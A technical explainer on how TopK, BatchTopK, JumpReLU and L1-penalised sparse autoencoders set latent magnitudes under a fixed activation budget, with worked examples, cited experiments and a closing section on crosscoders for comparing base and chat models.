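# Latent magnitudes in TopK and BatchTopK sparse autoencoders under a fixed activation budget

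## Sparse autoencoders, latent magnitudes and the activation budget

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each activation as a short list of latents, its hidden units, and gives each one a magnitude. Researchers use it for interpretability, because fifty latents that each respond to a recognisable pattern in text are easier to study than a vector of several thousand numbers with no obvious meaning.

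The list of active latents stays short only if training forces it to. Until 2024, training usually did this with a penalty on the magnitudes, which also made them too small. Two newer rules, TopK and BatchTopK, remove the penalty and the pressure it put on magnitudes to shrink. Instead, they fix how many latents may be active, either on each token (TopK) or on average across a batch of tokens (BatchTopK). This number is the activation budget, k. Tokens differ in how many latents they need, so a fixed budget has to leave some tokens with too few.

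Both rules are in current use. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of sparse autoencoders for seven Qwen models, uses TopK with budgets of 50 and 100. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares four designs, including BatchTopK with budgets of 80 and 160. The main alternative is JumpReLU, a threshold rule. Google DeepMind chose it for its Gemma Scope suites, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues.

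### From activation to latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a vector for each token, and every layer adds its output to that vector. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at a chosen layer is the activation that a sparse autoencoder most often takes as input. In Qwen3-1.7B, one of the models in the Qwen release, this activation has 2,048 entries.

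Those entries are hard to interpret individually because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard explanation rests on two hypotheses. The first is that the model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so an activation is roughly a sum of directions, each multiplied by a strength. The second, superposition, is that the model uses many more such directions than the space has dimensions, so they can be nearly but not exactly orthogonal. Barez and colleagues cite substantial evidence of nonlinear representations and treat the first hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

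*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be a sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Directions like these, which the model itself uses, are called features. A latent is a unit of the autoencoder, and it may not match a feature. Much of the older literature uses "feature" for both, which hides this possibility.

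Any one token involves only a few of the model's features. The autoencoder therefore has to find out which few, and how much of each. It does this in three steps:

p = E(x − b) + c

z = σ(p)

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Here x is the activation and M is the number of latents. The first line is the encoder. The matrix E compares the activation with each latent's encoder weights and produces one score per latent, the pre-activation; b and c are learned offsets. The second line applies the function σ, which turns pre-activations into magnitudes, most of which are zero. The third line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent's decoder direction d by its magnitude z and adds the results to get the reconstruction x̂. A latent is active on a token if its magnitude is above zero, and L0 is the number of active latents, on one token or averaged over many. For Qwen3-1.7B, the released autoencoders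 have about 32,000 latents, sixteen times the length of the activation. With a budget of 50, roughly one latent in 650 is active on a given token.

Training adjusts E, b, c and the decoder directions to make the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² small. This objective alone does not encourage sparsity. Gradient descent cannot minimize L0 directly, because a count does not change under small changes in the weights. The usual substitute is an L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the magnitudes, with the decoder directions constrained to have length one. Without that constraint, the autoencoder could halve every magnitude and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the autoencoder any sparser.

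### How the L1 penalty lowers magnitudes

Take an activation that consists of a single feature: x = a·d, where d has length one and a is the feature's strength. Suppose that the autoencoder has found the right direction and needs only to choose the magnitude z. The squared error is ‖a·d − z·d‖², which equals (z − a)², so the loss is

(z − a)² + λz, with z at least 0.

Its derivative is 2(z − a) + λ. Setting this to zero gives z = a − λ/2. If a is smaller than λ/2, the derivative is positive for every permitted z, so the best choice is z = 0.

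The correct magnitude, z = a, would give a perfect reconstruction but incur a penalty of λa, whereas z = a − λ/2 lowers the total loss to λa − λ²/4. A fully trained autoencoder under this loss therefore outputs a magnitude that is too low. This systematic lowering is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a = 1 and λ = 1, where the output is one half. Shrinkage subtracts the same amount whatever the strength, so weak latents lose a larger share: at λ = 1, a strength of 9 loses about 6 per cent, a strength of 2 loses a quarter, and a strength of 0.4 falls to zero.

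Statisticians had known about this effect since the 1990s from the Lasso, a form of regression with the same penalty. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) derives it for sparse autoencoders and tests for it in Pythia-70m, a small six-layer language model. In the first five layers, the reconstructions were on average only 84 to 89 per cent as long as the activations. Not all of that shortfall is shrinkage, because missing latents also shorten a reconstruction. To separate the two, Rajamanoharan and colleagues find the single scaling factor for all reconstructions that best fits them to the activations, and call its inverse γ. Shrinkage pushes γ below 1, whereas missing latents alone leave it at 1 when the directions are orthogonal.

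Most of the autoencoder's error had causes other than shrinkage. When Wright and Sharkey froze the choice of latents and retrained the decoder without the penalty, the squared error fell by about 9 per cent, and the extra perplexity from replacing the language model's activation with the reconstruction fell by 24 per cent. The one-latent formula was also only a rough guide to the correction each latent needs. It correctly predicts that weak latents need the larger proportional correction, but it has no term for how often a latent is active, and in the experiment frequency correlated with the correction at least as strongly as strength did. The formula is exact for an isolated latent but does not account for the overlap between latents in a trained dictionary.

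Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued more generally that an encoder both detects which latents are present and estimates how strong they are, and that the sparsity penalty is necessary for detection but harms estimation. Their Gated autoencoder gives each job its own part of the encoder. The rules that follow separate the two jobs more simply. For each rule, the useful questions are how it selects latents and what it then does to their values.

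### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

**TopK** keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token unchanged and sets the rest to zero. Makhzani and Frey introduced the rule for images in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* (2014, first circulated in 2013), before it was used on language models. They evaluated it by using the resulting codes to classify handwritten digits and photographs of toys. The selection step was the only nonlinearity in their network. They presented it as a fast approximation to an older sparse-coding algorithm, which alternates between estimating which units are active and solving for their values, whereas TopK selects the active units only once.

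Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI brought the TopK rule to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). Their largest autoencoder, for GPT-4, had 16 million latents. Their loss is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², with no L1 term. The code also sets any negative value among the top k to zero, so k is an upper bound on L0. They found that this made no visible difference, because the k largest values were almost always positive at reasonable budgets. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026), however, reports that the kth largest score is frequently negative as k grows. In those cases, the sign determines whether a borderline latent is active.

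With selection by rank, a latent that never enters the top k receives no gradient during training and may stay inactive permanently. Makhzani and Frey dealt with such "dead" units by starting with a large activation budget, for instance 100, and lowering it to 15 over the first half of training. Gao and colleagues added a second loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the remaining error.

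**BatchTopK** applies the activation budget to a whole batch rather than to each token. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) take all the pre-activations from a batch of n tokens, keep the n × k largest, and set the others to zero. With batches of 4,096 tokens and k = 32, they keep 131,072 values per batch, and some tokens can have more than others. As in TopK, the kept values pass through unchanged. At inference, a token's latents should not depend on the other tokens in the batch, so BatchTopK replaces the budget with a single threshold for all latents, estimated from a number of batches.

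**JumpReLU** keeps a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero, without any ranking. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) learn a separate threshold for each latent and explain the benefit by comparison with the plain ReLU, which zeroes only negative values. Pre-activations are often slightly positive when the feature is absent, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder's offset removes them but also lowers every genuine value by the same amount, which reintroduces shrinkage. A threshold removes the small values without changing the large ones.

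Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) showed in *AbsTopK* that these rules solve versions of one problem: find the non-negative z closest to the pre-activations in squared error, subject to a penalty or limit on z. An L1 penalty with weight λ subtracts λ/2 from every pre-activation and sets negative results to zero, which shrinks the values it keeps. A penalty of λ per active latent gives JumpReLU and a limit of k active latents gives TopK, both of which leave the values they keep unchanged. Omitting a latent with positive pre-activation a adds a² to the squared error, while including it adds a penalty of λ, so JumpReLU keeps the latent when a exceeds √λ. (Zhu and colleagues halve the squared error, so their L1 shift is λ and their JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ).)

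*Projecting Assumptions* (2025) describes TopK as a projection onto the set of vectors with at most k non-zero entries. This projection happens before the decoder, so it finds the vector in that set closest to the pre-activations. It picks the best k latents for reconstructing x only if the decoder directions are orthogonal and the encoder estimates their strengths correctly.

### Two tokens and six places

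Assume for now that both conditions hold. Each pre-activation then equals the true strength, and the squared error is the sum of the squared differences for each latent. A simple token, whose activation needs few latents, has strengths 9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A dense token, which needs many, has strengths 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. With a budget of k = 3, BatchTopK keeps six latent activations across the two tokens.

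| Rule | Simple token | Dense token | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 3 | 9, 0.4, 0.3 | 6, 5, 4 | 13.04 |
| BatchTopK, six places | 9 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.29 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 1 | 9 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 0.29 |
| L1 penalty, λ = 1 | 8.5 | 5.5, 4.5, 3.5, 2.5, 1.5 | 1.79 |

TopK keeps three latents for each token. On the simple token, these include latents with magnitudes 0.4 and 0.3, which reduce the squared error by only 0.25. On the dense token, TopK drops latents with magnitudes 3 and 2, which adds 13 to the squared error. BatchTopK keeps those two larger latents instead of the two smaller ones. Gao and colleagues had already written in 2024 that using exactly k latents for every token was probably suboptimal and that it would be better to constrain the average.

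The L1 penalty selects the same six latents as BatchTopK but lowers each by 0.5, which adds 6 × 0.5² = 1.5 to the error. γ is about 0.92 in the L1 row and exactly 1 in the other three, even though TopK's reconstruction of the dense token is 8 per cent too short.

TopK does worst here by a wide margin, but the margin depends on the choice of tokens. If both tokens had three strong latents and nothing else, TopK would make no error and L1 would still shrink all six. With other numbers, it would still be true that refitting the magnitudes can correct L1's shrinkage but cannot restore latents that TopK dropped. In this example, keeping L1's six latents and refitting their magnitudes reduces the error to 0.29, whereas refitting the latents TopK kept would not recover the 3 and the 2.

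The cut-off is the boundary between the lowest selected pre-activation and the highest rejected one. Under TopK, it lies between 0.2 and 0.3 on the simple token and between 3 and 4 on the dense one, so a latent with a pre-activation of 2 would be active on the simple token but inactive on the dense one. A latent's active margin is the amount by which its pre-activation exceeds the cut-off. On the simple token, the latent at 9 has a margin of almost 9. The latent at 0.3 has a margin of at most 0.1, and a small change in the input could make it inactive.

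BatchTopK applies a single cut-off to the whole batch, here somewhere between 0.4 and 2, which is why a JumpReLU threshold of 1 reproduces its result. That cut-off still depends on which other tokens are in the batch. If a second copy of the dense token replaces the simple one, the six places go to 6, 6, 5, 5, 4 and 4, and both copies again lose their 3 and 2.

### What the example takes for granted

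Real dictionaries are not orthogonal, encoders make errors, and the true strengths are unknown. This leaves open three questions whose answers were assumed in the example.

TopK and BatchTopK remove the L1 penalty, which is one cause of bias in latent magnitudes. OpenAI's team tested whether this also removed shrinkage by refitting the magnitudes of the latents that TopK had kept. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) ran the same kind of test in a small artificial model. Refitting raised the L1 magnitudes by 22.5 per cent and changed the TopK magnitudes by 0.05 per cent. Individual magnitudes can still be wrong when the average change is close to zero, because errors can cancel out. When directions overlap, part of one latent's strength can leak into another's pre-activation, and passing that value through unchanged preserves the error.

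Makhzani and Frey proved a condition under which TopK keeps the right latents. Suppose that an activation is an exact weighted sum of k unit-length directions, that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, and that μ is the largest overlap (absolute inner product) between any two directions in the dictionary. Then the k largest pre-activations belong to the true latents whenever kμ is at most the weakest strength divided by twice the strongest. The dense token, with all five latents allowed, requires μ below about 0.033. The simple token, with its four, requires μ below 0.003, because overlap with the strong latent can easily outweigh a strength of 0.2. A dictionary of 32,000 directions in 2,048 dimensions cannot meet the second requirement, because a standard geometric bound keeps its μ above about 0.02. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so TopK may still choose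 correctly when the condition fails. But it does not guarantee that TopK will keep weak latents next to a strong one, and a budget that is too small cuts true latents even when the ranking is perfect.

The selection rules don't ensure that a latent's direction matches a feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a wrong budget can itself push latents towards mixtures of several features. Even a latent whose direction closely matches a feature may not become active when that feature is present. Bal checked latents whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with known features. In a poorly trained TopK autoencoder, 17 of 22 such latents never became active when their feature was present, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one.

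## OpenAI's TopK autoencoders: refined magnitudes and changed budgets

In 2024, Gao and colleagues ran two experiments on the values that a TopK encoder produces. The first was their refitting test, in which magnitudes did well, with qualifications. In the second, they changed the budget without changing the trained weights, and they found that pre-activations well below the cut-off are poor substitutes for magnitudes.

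### Refitting the magnitudes of a fixed set of latents

The refinement test has four steps:

1. Run the encoder on an activation and record which latents are active.
2. Freeze that set of latents and the decoder.
3. Find the non-negative magnitudes for those latents that give the smallest squared error, leaving every other latent at zero.
4. Compare these magnitudes with the encoder's.

For step 3, OpenAI's team used projected gradient descent, which moves the magnitudes a little in the direction that lowers the error, resets any negative value to zero, and repeats. If no magnitude ends at zero, the answer is the ordinary least-squares solution

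z_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹ D_Sᵀ(x − b),

where the columns of D_S are the decoder directions of the active latents. The term D_Sᵀ(x − b) measures how far the activation extends along each direction, and the inverse corrects for the overlap between directions. If the directions are orthogonal and have length one, there is nothing to correct.

In ReLU autoencoders trained with an L1 penalty, refitting raised the magnitudes on average, as expected from shrinkage. In TopK autoencoders, it did not raise them on average, and individual magnitudes changed less. Refitting noticeably reduced the squared error for both kinds and improved the language model's next-token predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activation. TopK magnitudes were therefore not too low on average, but they could still be improved.

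Refitting closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK. The refitted magnitudes are the best ones for the chosen latents and directions, so the rest of the gap must come from the choice of latents or from the dictionary.

The result for TopK is close to what training should produce. Multiplying every pre-activation by 1.01 leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same latents stay active with magnitudes 1 per cent larger. If that reduced the average error, gradient descent could make the change by scaling the encoder's weights and offsets. At the end of successful training, no common scaling factor can reduce the error further, so γ, the measure of overall shrinkage from the previous section, equals 1. This argument does not hold with an L1 penalty, because larger magnitudes increase the penalty. A γ of 1 rules out a uniform shortfall in the magnitudes, but the average refit need not be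 exactly zero.

Researchers now rely on this property to interpret magnitudes. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) says that TopK allows a model to learn "precise feature strengths". In it, Cheng, Lu and colleagues study a DeepSeek reasoning model that either works through a mathematics problem at length or answers directly, and train a separate TopK autoencoder for each mode. They rank latents by their total magnitude over many tokens and compare the values across difficulty levels. The strongest latent in the reasoning mode averages 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on medium problems and 73.9 on hard problems.

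OpenAI's test partly supports this use. Errors can cancel in sums over many tokens. But the test pooled all latents, so one latent's magnitudes could still be consistently too high and another's too low, and a ranking of individual latents would contain those errors. The test also doesn't justify comparing magnitudes between two separately trained dictionaries, as Cheng and colleagues do when they contrast a mean of about 9.0 in the reasoning mode with about 11.7 in the direct mode.

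### Why magnitudes can be right on average and wrong on every token

Suppose an encoder computes each latent's pre-activation as the inner product of its direction with the token's activation. Token A contains two features with strengths 5 and 3, whose directions have a cosine of 0.2. The pre-activations are 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 5.6 and 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4.0, both too high. Token B contains two features with the same strengths, but their directions have a cosine of −0.2, so the pre-activations are 4.4 and 2.0, both too low.

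Refitting restores 5 and 3 on both tokens. All four values were wrong before the refit, but their average stays at 4.0. The refit removes a squared error of 1.60 on token A and 1.12 on token B. OpenAI's team likewise found that refitting TopK magnitudes improved reconstruction without shifting their average.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) derives the same inflation for matching pursuit, an algorithm that picks latents one at a time and never revises a magnitude. If two features have strengths α₁ and α₂ and their directions have cosine ρ, the first latent picked is assigned a magnitude of α₁ + α₂ρ. An iterative solver can correct this by adjusting all the magnitudes together, whereas a sparse autoencoder computes them in a single pass.

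The resulting loss of accuracy, called the amortisation gap, is the difference between the code that an encoder produces in one pass and the best sparse code for that activation. The term comes from spreading the computation needed to solve the problem over training, so that each new activation needs only one small calculation. Zhu and colleagues describe the encoder as a single step of an iterative sparse-coding algorithm, with separately learned weights that reduce the error from stopping after one step. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap vanishes only if the encoder is expressive enough and trained well enough to find an optimal code for every activation.

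O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the usual encoder, a linear map followed by a ReLU, cannot meet this standard for all sparse codes. They leave TopK to future work, but a similar argument applies to it.

Suppose an activation space with M dimensions contains N features, where N is larger than M, and any two features can occur together. Let R_ij be the response of latent i's encoder weights to one unit of feature j. When features i and j have strengths a_i and a_j, the pre-activation of latent i is R_ii a_i + R_ij a_j, plus an offset. TopK passes this value through unchanged. For it to equal a_i whatever the two strengths are, R_ii must be 1, and R_ij and the offset must be 0. If this held for every pair, R would be the N × N identity matrix, which has rank N. But R has rank at most M, because every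 response depends on an activation with only M entries. So the latents cannot all match their features' strengths for every pair.

The proof doesn't establish how large the errors are. O'Neill and colleagues describe their theorem as a worst-case result about recovering every sparse code exactly, and note that earlier work found conditions under which a one-pass encoder recovers most randomly drawn codes. The gap in their own experiments was moderate. They gave each encoder the true dictionary of 16 artificial features in 8 dimensions, with three features active at a time. An encoder with a hidden layer reached a correlation with the true strengths nearly 10 per cent higher than the standard encoder's, and optimising each code separately did better still.

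On GPT-2 small, adding a hidden layer to the encoder reduced the normalised squared error from 0.061 to 0.055, while the average number of active latents fell from 35.7 to 31.1. Both autoencoders had an L1 penalty, so this comparison does not measure the gap for TopK.

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, measured it directly for TopK, on layer 3 of Pythia-70M with 4,096 latents and k = 64. The comparison uses orthogonal matching pursuit, which selects the latent that best matches the remaining error, refits the magnitudes of all the latents selected so far, and repeats. A faster variant selects several latents per round. With one round, it selects all 64 at once and refits their magnitudes, which is close to OpenAI's test. The table gives results for an unusual autoencoder in which each decoder direction has 7 non-zero entries out of 512. Relative error is the length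 of the error divided by the length of the activation.

| Method | Relative error | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 | 1,798,710 |
| 1 round of selection, then refit | 0.546 | 689,364 |
| 2 rounds | 0.513 | 410,614 |
| 4 rounds | 0.489 | 214,774 |
| 64 rounds | 0.458 | 13,305 |

The single refit achieves about a fifth of the total improvement. Mendoza-Smith attributes that fifth to better magnitudes, though the one-round method and the encoder agree on only about 82 per cent of the latents, so some of it may come from choosing different latents. Most of the remaining improvement depends on choosing latents based on what the earlier ones have already explained, so a test that keeps the encoder's choice fixed cannot detect it.

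For an ordinary TopK autoencoder on the same layer, the full 64-round search reduced the relative error from 0.343 to 0.270. On a laptop-class processor, the search processed about 3 tokens per second, while the encoder processed 67,000. The training set had only 200,000 tokens, and longer training might narrow the gap in error. Even so, the result confirms for TopK that a slower method can improve an encoder's codes even when the encoder causes no shrinkage, as OpenAI's refits had suggested.

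A better reconstruction does not necessarily bring magnitudes closer to the strengths of real features. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data with known features by replacing the encoders of trained autoencoders with FISTA, an iterative solver, while keeping the learned dictionaries. This did not meaningfully improve recovery of the true features. When they gave FISTA the true dictionary instead, its codes correlated at 0.95 or higher with the true strengths on data like the training data, even with 10,000 features. The learned dictionary vectors had about the right length but often pointed in the wrong direction, with average cosines to the true directions ranging from 0.33 to 0.93 across types of autoencoder.

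These findings are compatible with Mendoza-Smith's because the two experiments measure different things. A solver can use a flawed dictionary more effectively and so reconstruct the activation better, but it cannot turn a mixture of features into a single one. (The correlation measure also ignores scale, so it would not reveal uniform shrinkage.)

### Two limits on what refitting can show

**Short reconstructions without shrinkage.** Missing latents also shorten reconstructions. When the magnitudes are refitted, the explained variance determines how much shorter they are. Here u is the activation minus the decoder's offset b, û is the reconstruction minus b, and r = u − û is the remaining error.

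At the refitted values, r is orthogonal to the direction of every latent with a positive magnitude, because otherwise a small change in that magnitude would lower the error. Since û is a weighted sum of those directions, r is orthogonal to û too. Pythagoras' theorem then gives

‖u‖² = ‖û‖² + ‖r‖².

Average this over tokens and divide by the average of ‖u‖². If b is the mean activation, the error term becomes the unexplained share of the variance, so

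(root-mean-square length of û) / (root-mean-square length of u) = √(explained variance).

The ratio is √0.9, or about 0.95, at 90 per cent explained variance, and about 0.89 at 80 per cent. Making every magnitude larger would increase the error.

In *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder on Gemma-2 2B with k = 64. It explained 85.8 per cent of the variance. Even with no shrinkage, refitted reconstructions with the same explained variance would be 93 per cent as long as the centred activations.

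A length ratio is still useful alongside the explained variance. If the ratio is L and the explained variance is V, the best common scaling factor for the reconstructions is ½(1 + V/L²). The reconstructions are shrunk overall when this factor is above 1, which happens when L is below √V. With V = 0.9 and L = 0.95, the factor is almost exactly 1, so there is essentially no overall shrinkage even though L is below 1. With V = 0.9 and L = 0.90, it is about 1.06, so all the magnitudes should rise by about 6 per cent.

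**Magnitudes that absorb missing latents.** The best magnitude for a latent also depends on which other latents the budget has cut. Take token A again, with x = 5d₁ + 3d₂ and a cosine of 0.2 between the directions, and allow only one active latent. If the first latent has magnitude z, the squared error is

‖(5 − z)d₁ + 3d₂‖² = (5 − z)² + 9 + 1.2(5 − z).

Setting the derivative to zero gives z = 5.6. The kept latent's magnitude increases by 3 × 0.2 = 0.6, the component of the missing latent's contribution along the kept latent's direction. This lowers the squared error from 9 to 8.64. With a cosine of −0.2, the best magnitude would be 4.4.

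The simple encoder described earlier also produces 5.6 for this latent. The test compares that output with the refitted magnitude, which depends on k. With a budget of one, refitting would leave the magnitude at 5.6, so it would pass the test despite being 12 per cent above the feature's strength. With a budget of two, refitting would lower it to 5.

A refit that leaves the average magnitude unchanged therefore shows that the magnitudes suit the reconstruction task, given the latents that survived, but not that they equal the strengths of the features. With many cut latents, positive and negative overlaps may roughly cancel. If features that often occur together also tend to have similar directions, the overlaps may not cancel, and the surviving magnitudes would be too high. OpenAI's test cannot distinguish these cases because it includes no independent measure of the features' strengths.

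### Running a trained autoencoder with another budget

In their second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested whether a TopK autoencoder learns a progressive code, in which the latents with the largest magnitudes give a rough reconstruction and each further latent refines it. They replaced the training budget k of trained autoencoders with a different budget, k′, without further training.

TopK gave a progressive code only up to about the training budget. When k′ was slightly above k, the squared error continued to fall, as Makhzani and Frey had also observed. At larger values of k′ it rose substantially. The language model's prediction loss was less sensitive. OpenAI's team described this as a kind of overfitting to k. (They also tried a fixed threshold in place of k′, with results that matter for BatchTopK at inference.)

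The rise in error shows that many pre-activations below the cut-off would be wrong as magnitudes. Suppose that a rejected latent has pre-activation p and that its direction has an inner product q with the remaining error. Adding it changes the squared error by

p² − 2pq,

which is an improvement only if p is less than 2q. If the budget has cut a real feature and the encoder has estimated its strength correctly, q equals p and the error falls by p². If the kept latents have already explained everything that the rejected latent responds to, q is zero and the error rises by p².

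The second case arises easily when directions overlap. Let the activation be 5d₁, and let a second latent's direction d₂ have cosine 0.6 with d₁. The second latent's pre-activation is 0.6 × 5 = 3, even though its own feature is absent. The reconstruction is perfect with k = 1, but with k′ = 2 it becomes 5d₁ + 3d₂, which has a squared error of 9. A refit would set the second magnitude to zero, but the encoder does not refit.

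Training does little to prevent this. TopK's reconstruction loss depends only on the selected latents, so a rejected value on a given token can be too high without increasing the loss. A latent just below the cut-off may still have a reasonable value, because it is probably active on similar tokens and training has corrected it there. This would explain why the error falls slightly at first. Further down the ranking, values that repeat what the selected latents already contribute seem to outweigh the missing features.

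Balagansky and colleagues found a related pattern in the decoder. They ordered the directions used in a reconstruction by latent magnitude and measured the cosine similarity between them. In an ordinary TopK autoencoder, similarity increased as magnitude fell.

Raising k′ on a finished autoencoder is therefore a poor way to look for features that the budget excluded. The additional latents may include some of them, but their pre-activations are not reliable estimates of strength, and a large value can reflect a stronger neighbour instead.

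Lowering k′ is safer but also has drawbacks. On Gemma-2 2B, Balagansky and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with k = 128 and ran them with k′ = 64 and 32. The number of almost dead latents, those active on fewer than one token in 100,000, rose as the budget fell. A latent that usually ranks between 33rd and 128th is active at the training budget but almost never at k′ = 32.

ReLU autoencoders are trained without a fixed k, and their error fell as k′ increased until it included every latent with a positive value. OpenAI's team also found that training a ReLU autoencoder with a low L1 penalty and then cutting the weakest latents sometimes worked better than reaching the same sparsity with a higher penalty. One likely reason is that the lower penalty shrinks the remaining latents less.

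### Training for several budgets at once

OpenAI's remedy, Multi-TopK, sums the reconstruction losses for more than one budget. If L(k) is the squared error with k active latents, L(k) + L(4k)/8 was enough to give a progressive code over the whole range OpenAI tested. With k = 32, for example, the latents ranked 33rd to 128th also affect the loss, so training can correct their values. Reconstruction at k itself was slightly worse than with plain TopK.

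The two-feature example suggests why training on several budgets might increase the error at a given budget. The best magnitude for the first latent is 5.6 when one latent is allowed and 5 when two are allowed, but an encoder gives it the same value in both cases. If training weights the two budgets equally, the best compromise is 5.31 for the first latent and 2.94 for the second. The squared error with both latents active is then 0.09, when it could have been zero. Multi-budget training makes the lower-ranked values more useful, but it also makes every magnitude depend on the chosen budgets and their weights.

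HierarchicalTopK, the method that Balagansky and colleagues propose, extends the idea to every budget up to a maximum K. It ranks the latents by magnitude, reconstructs the activation from the first one, then the first two, and so on, and averages the K squared errors:

L = (1/K) Σ ‖x − x̂_j‖², for j = 1 to K.

With K = 128, the largest latent appears in all 128 reconstructions and the smallest in only one. The loss therefore puts most weight on ranking the largest latents correctly.

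They trained one such autoencoder with 65,536 latents on a billion tokens, using layer 12 of Gemma-2 2B, and compared it with separate TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders for budgets of 32, 64 and 128. The single model matched or beat them at every budget up to 128, so the compromise in the two-feature example caused no visible loss here. It also kept more latents in use when they lowered the budget. Its score on an automated interpretability test was almost the same with 128 active latents as with 32, whereas the separately trained autoencoders tended to become less interpretable as the budget grew. The evidence comes from one language model, and they note that they did not check the automated scores against human judgement.

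The method has no special advantage above its maximum budget. BatchTopK, trained with an average of 128 active latents per token, continued to improve between 128 and 512. Balagansky and colleagues attribute this improvement to the varying number of active latents per token during training, which exposes the autoencoder to a range of budgets without changing the loss.

The extra computation is small because a running sum over the ranked latents gives all 128 reconstructions in one pass. A training step took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92 for a TopK implementation with the same optimisations and 10.48 for OpenAI's original code, and peak memory was practically identical. Calculating the loss only at every eighth budget gave equally good results. Calculating it only at every 64th made reconstruction worse at budgets below 128 but better above that.

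Values below the cut-off can also be penalised directly. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) does this in TopK autoencoders for vision models by adding sparsity penalties before the TopK step, which removes those values. Depending on its form, such a penalty could again push down the magnitudes that survive.

Several related methods are named after Matryoshka dolls, but they do not all nest the same thing. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) nests dictionaries. The first block of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, the first two blocks must do so together, and so on. This makes the early latents more general, but the method does not train one autoencoder for several values of k. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also nests dictionaries, in TopK autoencoders, and reports that each training step takes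 about 1.25 times as long, with a smaller overhead for larger models.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) use nested budgets to train autoencoders on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared vector space. Their main autoencoder has 6,144 latents, and its training loss combines the losses at budgets that roughly double from 64 until they include every latent. One version weights all budgets equally, and another gives smaller budgets more weight. At inference, they remove the budget and keep every positive pre-activation.

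On ImageNet images, the version that favours small budgets left 0.7 per cent of the variance unexplained, compared with 1.1 per cent for TopK with k = 256 and 17.2 per cent with k = 64. But it had roughly 1,050 latents active on a typical image (about 83 per cent were zero), four times as many as the larger TopK budget. The equally weighted version left 0.2 per cent unexplained, with about 1,550 active. These figures show that training on many budgets makes a very large number of latents usable together, but not that it improves reconstruction from the same number of latents.

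Zaigrajew and colleagues came closer to a fair comparison in a smaller experiment. They trained with just two budgets, 128 and 256, and obtained sparsity similar to TopK with k = 128 and reconstruction comparable to TopK with k = 256. They also repeated OpenAI's test of changing the budget after training. TopK autoencoders trained with k = 32 and k = 64 stopped improving soon after the budget rose past its training value, while the multi-budget versions continued to improve. At the smallest budgets, TopK with k = 32 was slightly ahead. Their implementation runs the decoder separately for each budget, and they list these additional passes as a limitation.

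Their autoencoders also produced some very large magnitudes, above 15, which they suspected could lead to latents that combine several concepts. They tried a soft cap, which replaces each magnitude z with c·tanh(z/c), where c is the maximum. The cap hardly changes small magnitudes but reduces a magnitude equal to c by 24 per cent, so unlike the L1 penalty, it shrinks the strongest latents most. In the version that favours small budgets, the unexplained variance rose from 0.7 to 1.0 per cent.

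## Comparing a base model with its chat version: L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders

In a single autoencoder, shrinkage reduces accuracy somewhat, and refitting the magnitudes can recover some of what was lost. When researchers compare two models, shrinkage can also make one model appear to lack a feature it has, by reducing that feature's contribution to zero.

Researchers usually compare a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with the chat version a developer makes by training it further on conversations. They want to know which features the further training added. In 2025, one team found that the answer depended heavily on whether they trained the crosscoder with an L1 penalty or BatchTopK.

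### One magnitude, two decoders

The tool for this comparison is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced at Anthropic. It is a sparse autoencoder that reads both models' activations on the same token. Each latent j has a single magnitude z_j, which the two models share, but a separate decoder vector for each model:

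x̂_base = b_base + Σ z_j d_j,base

x̂_chat = b_chat + Σ z_j d_j,chat

The decoder vectors can have any length. If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model, its base vector has no use and should shrink towards zero. The relative decoder norm turns this into a score, where ‖d‖ is the length of a vector:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

A score of 0 means only the base model uses the latent, ½ means both models use it equally, and 1 means only the chat model uses it.

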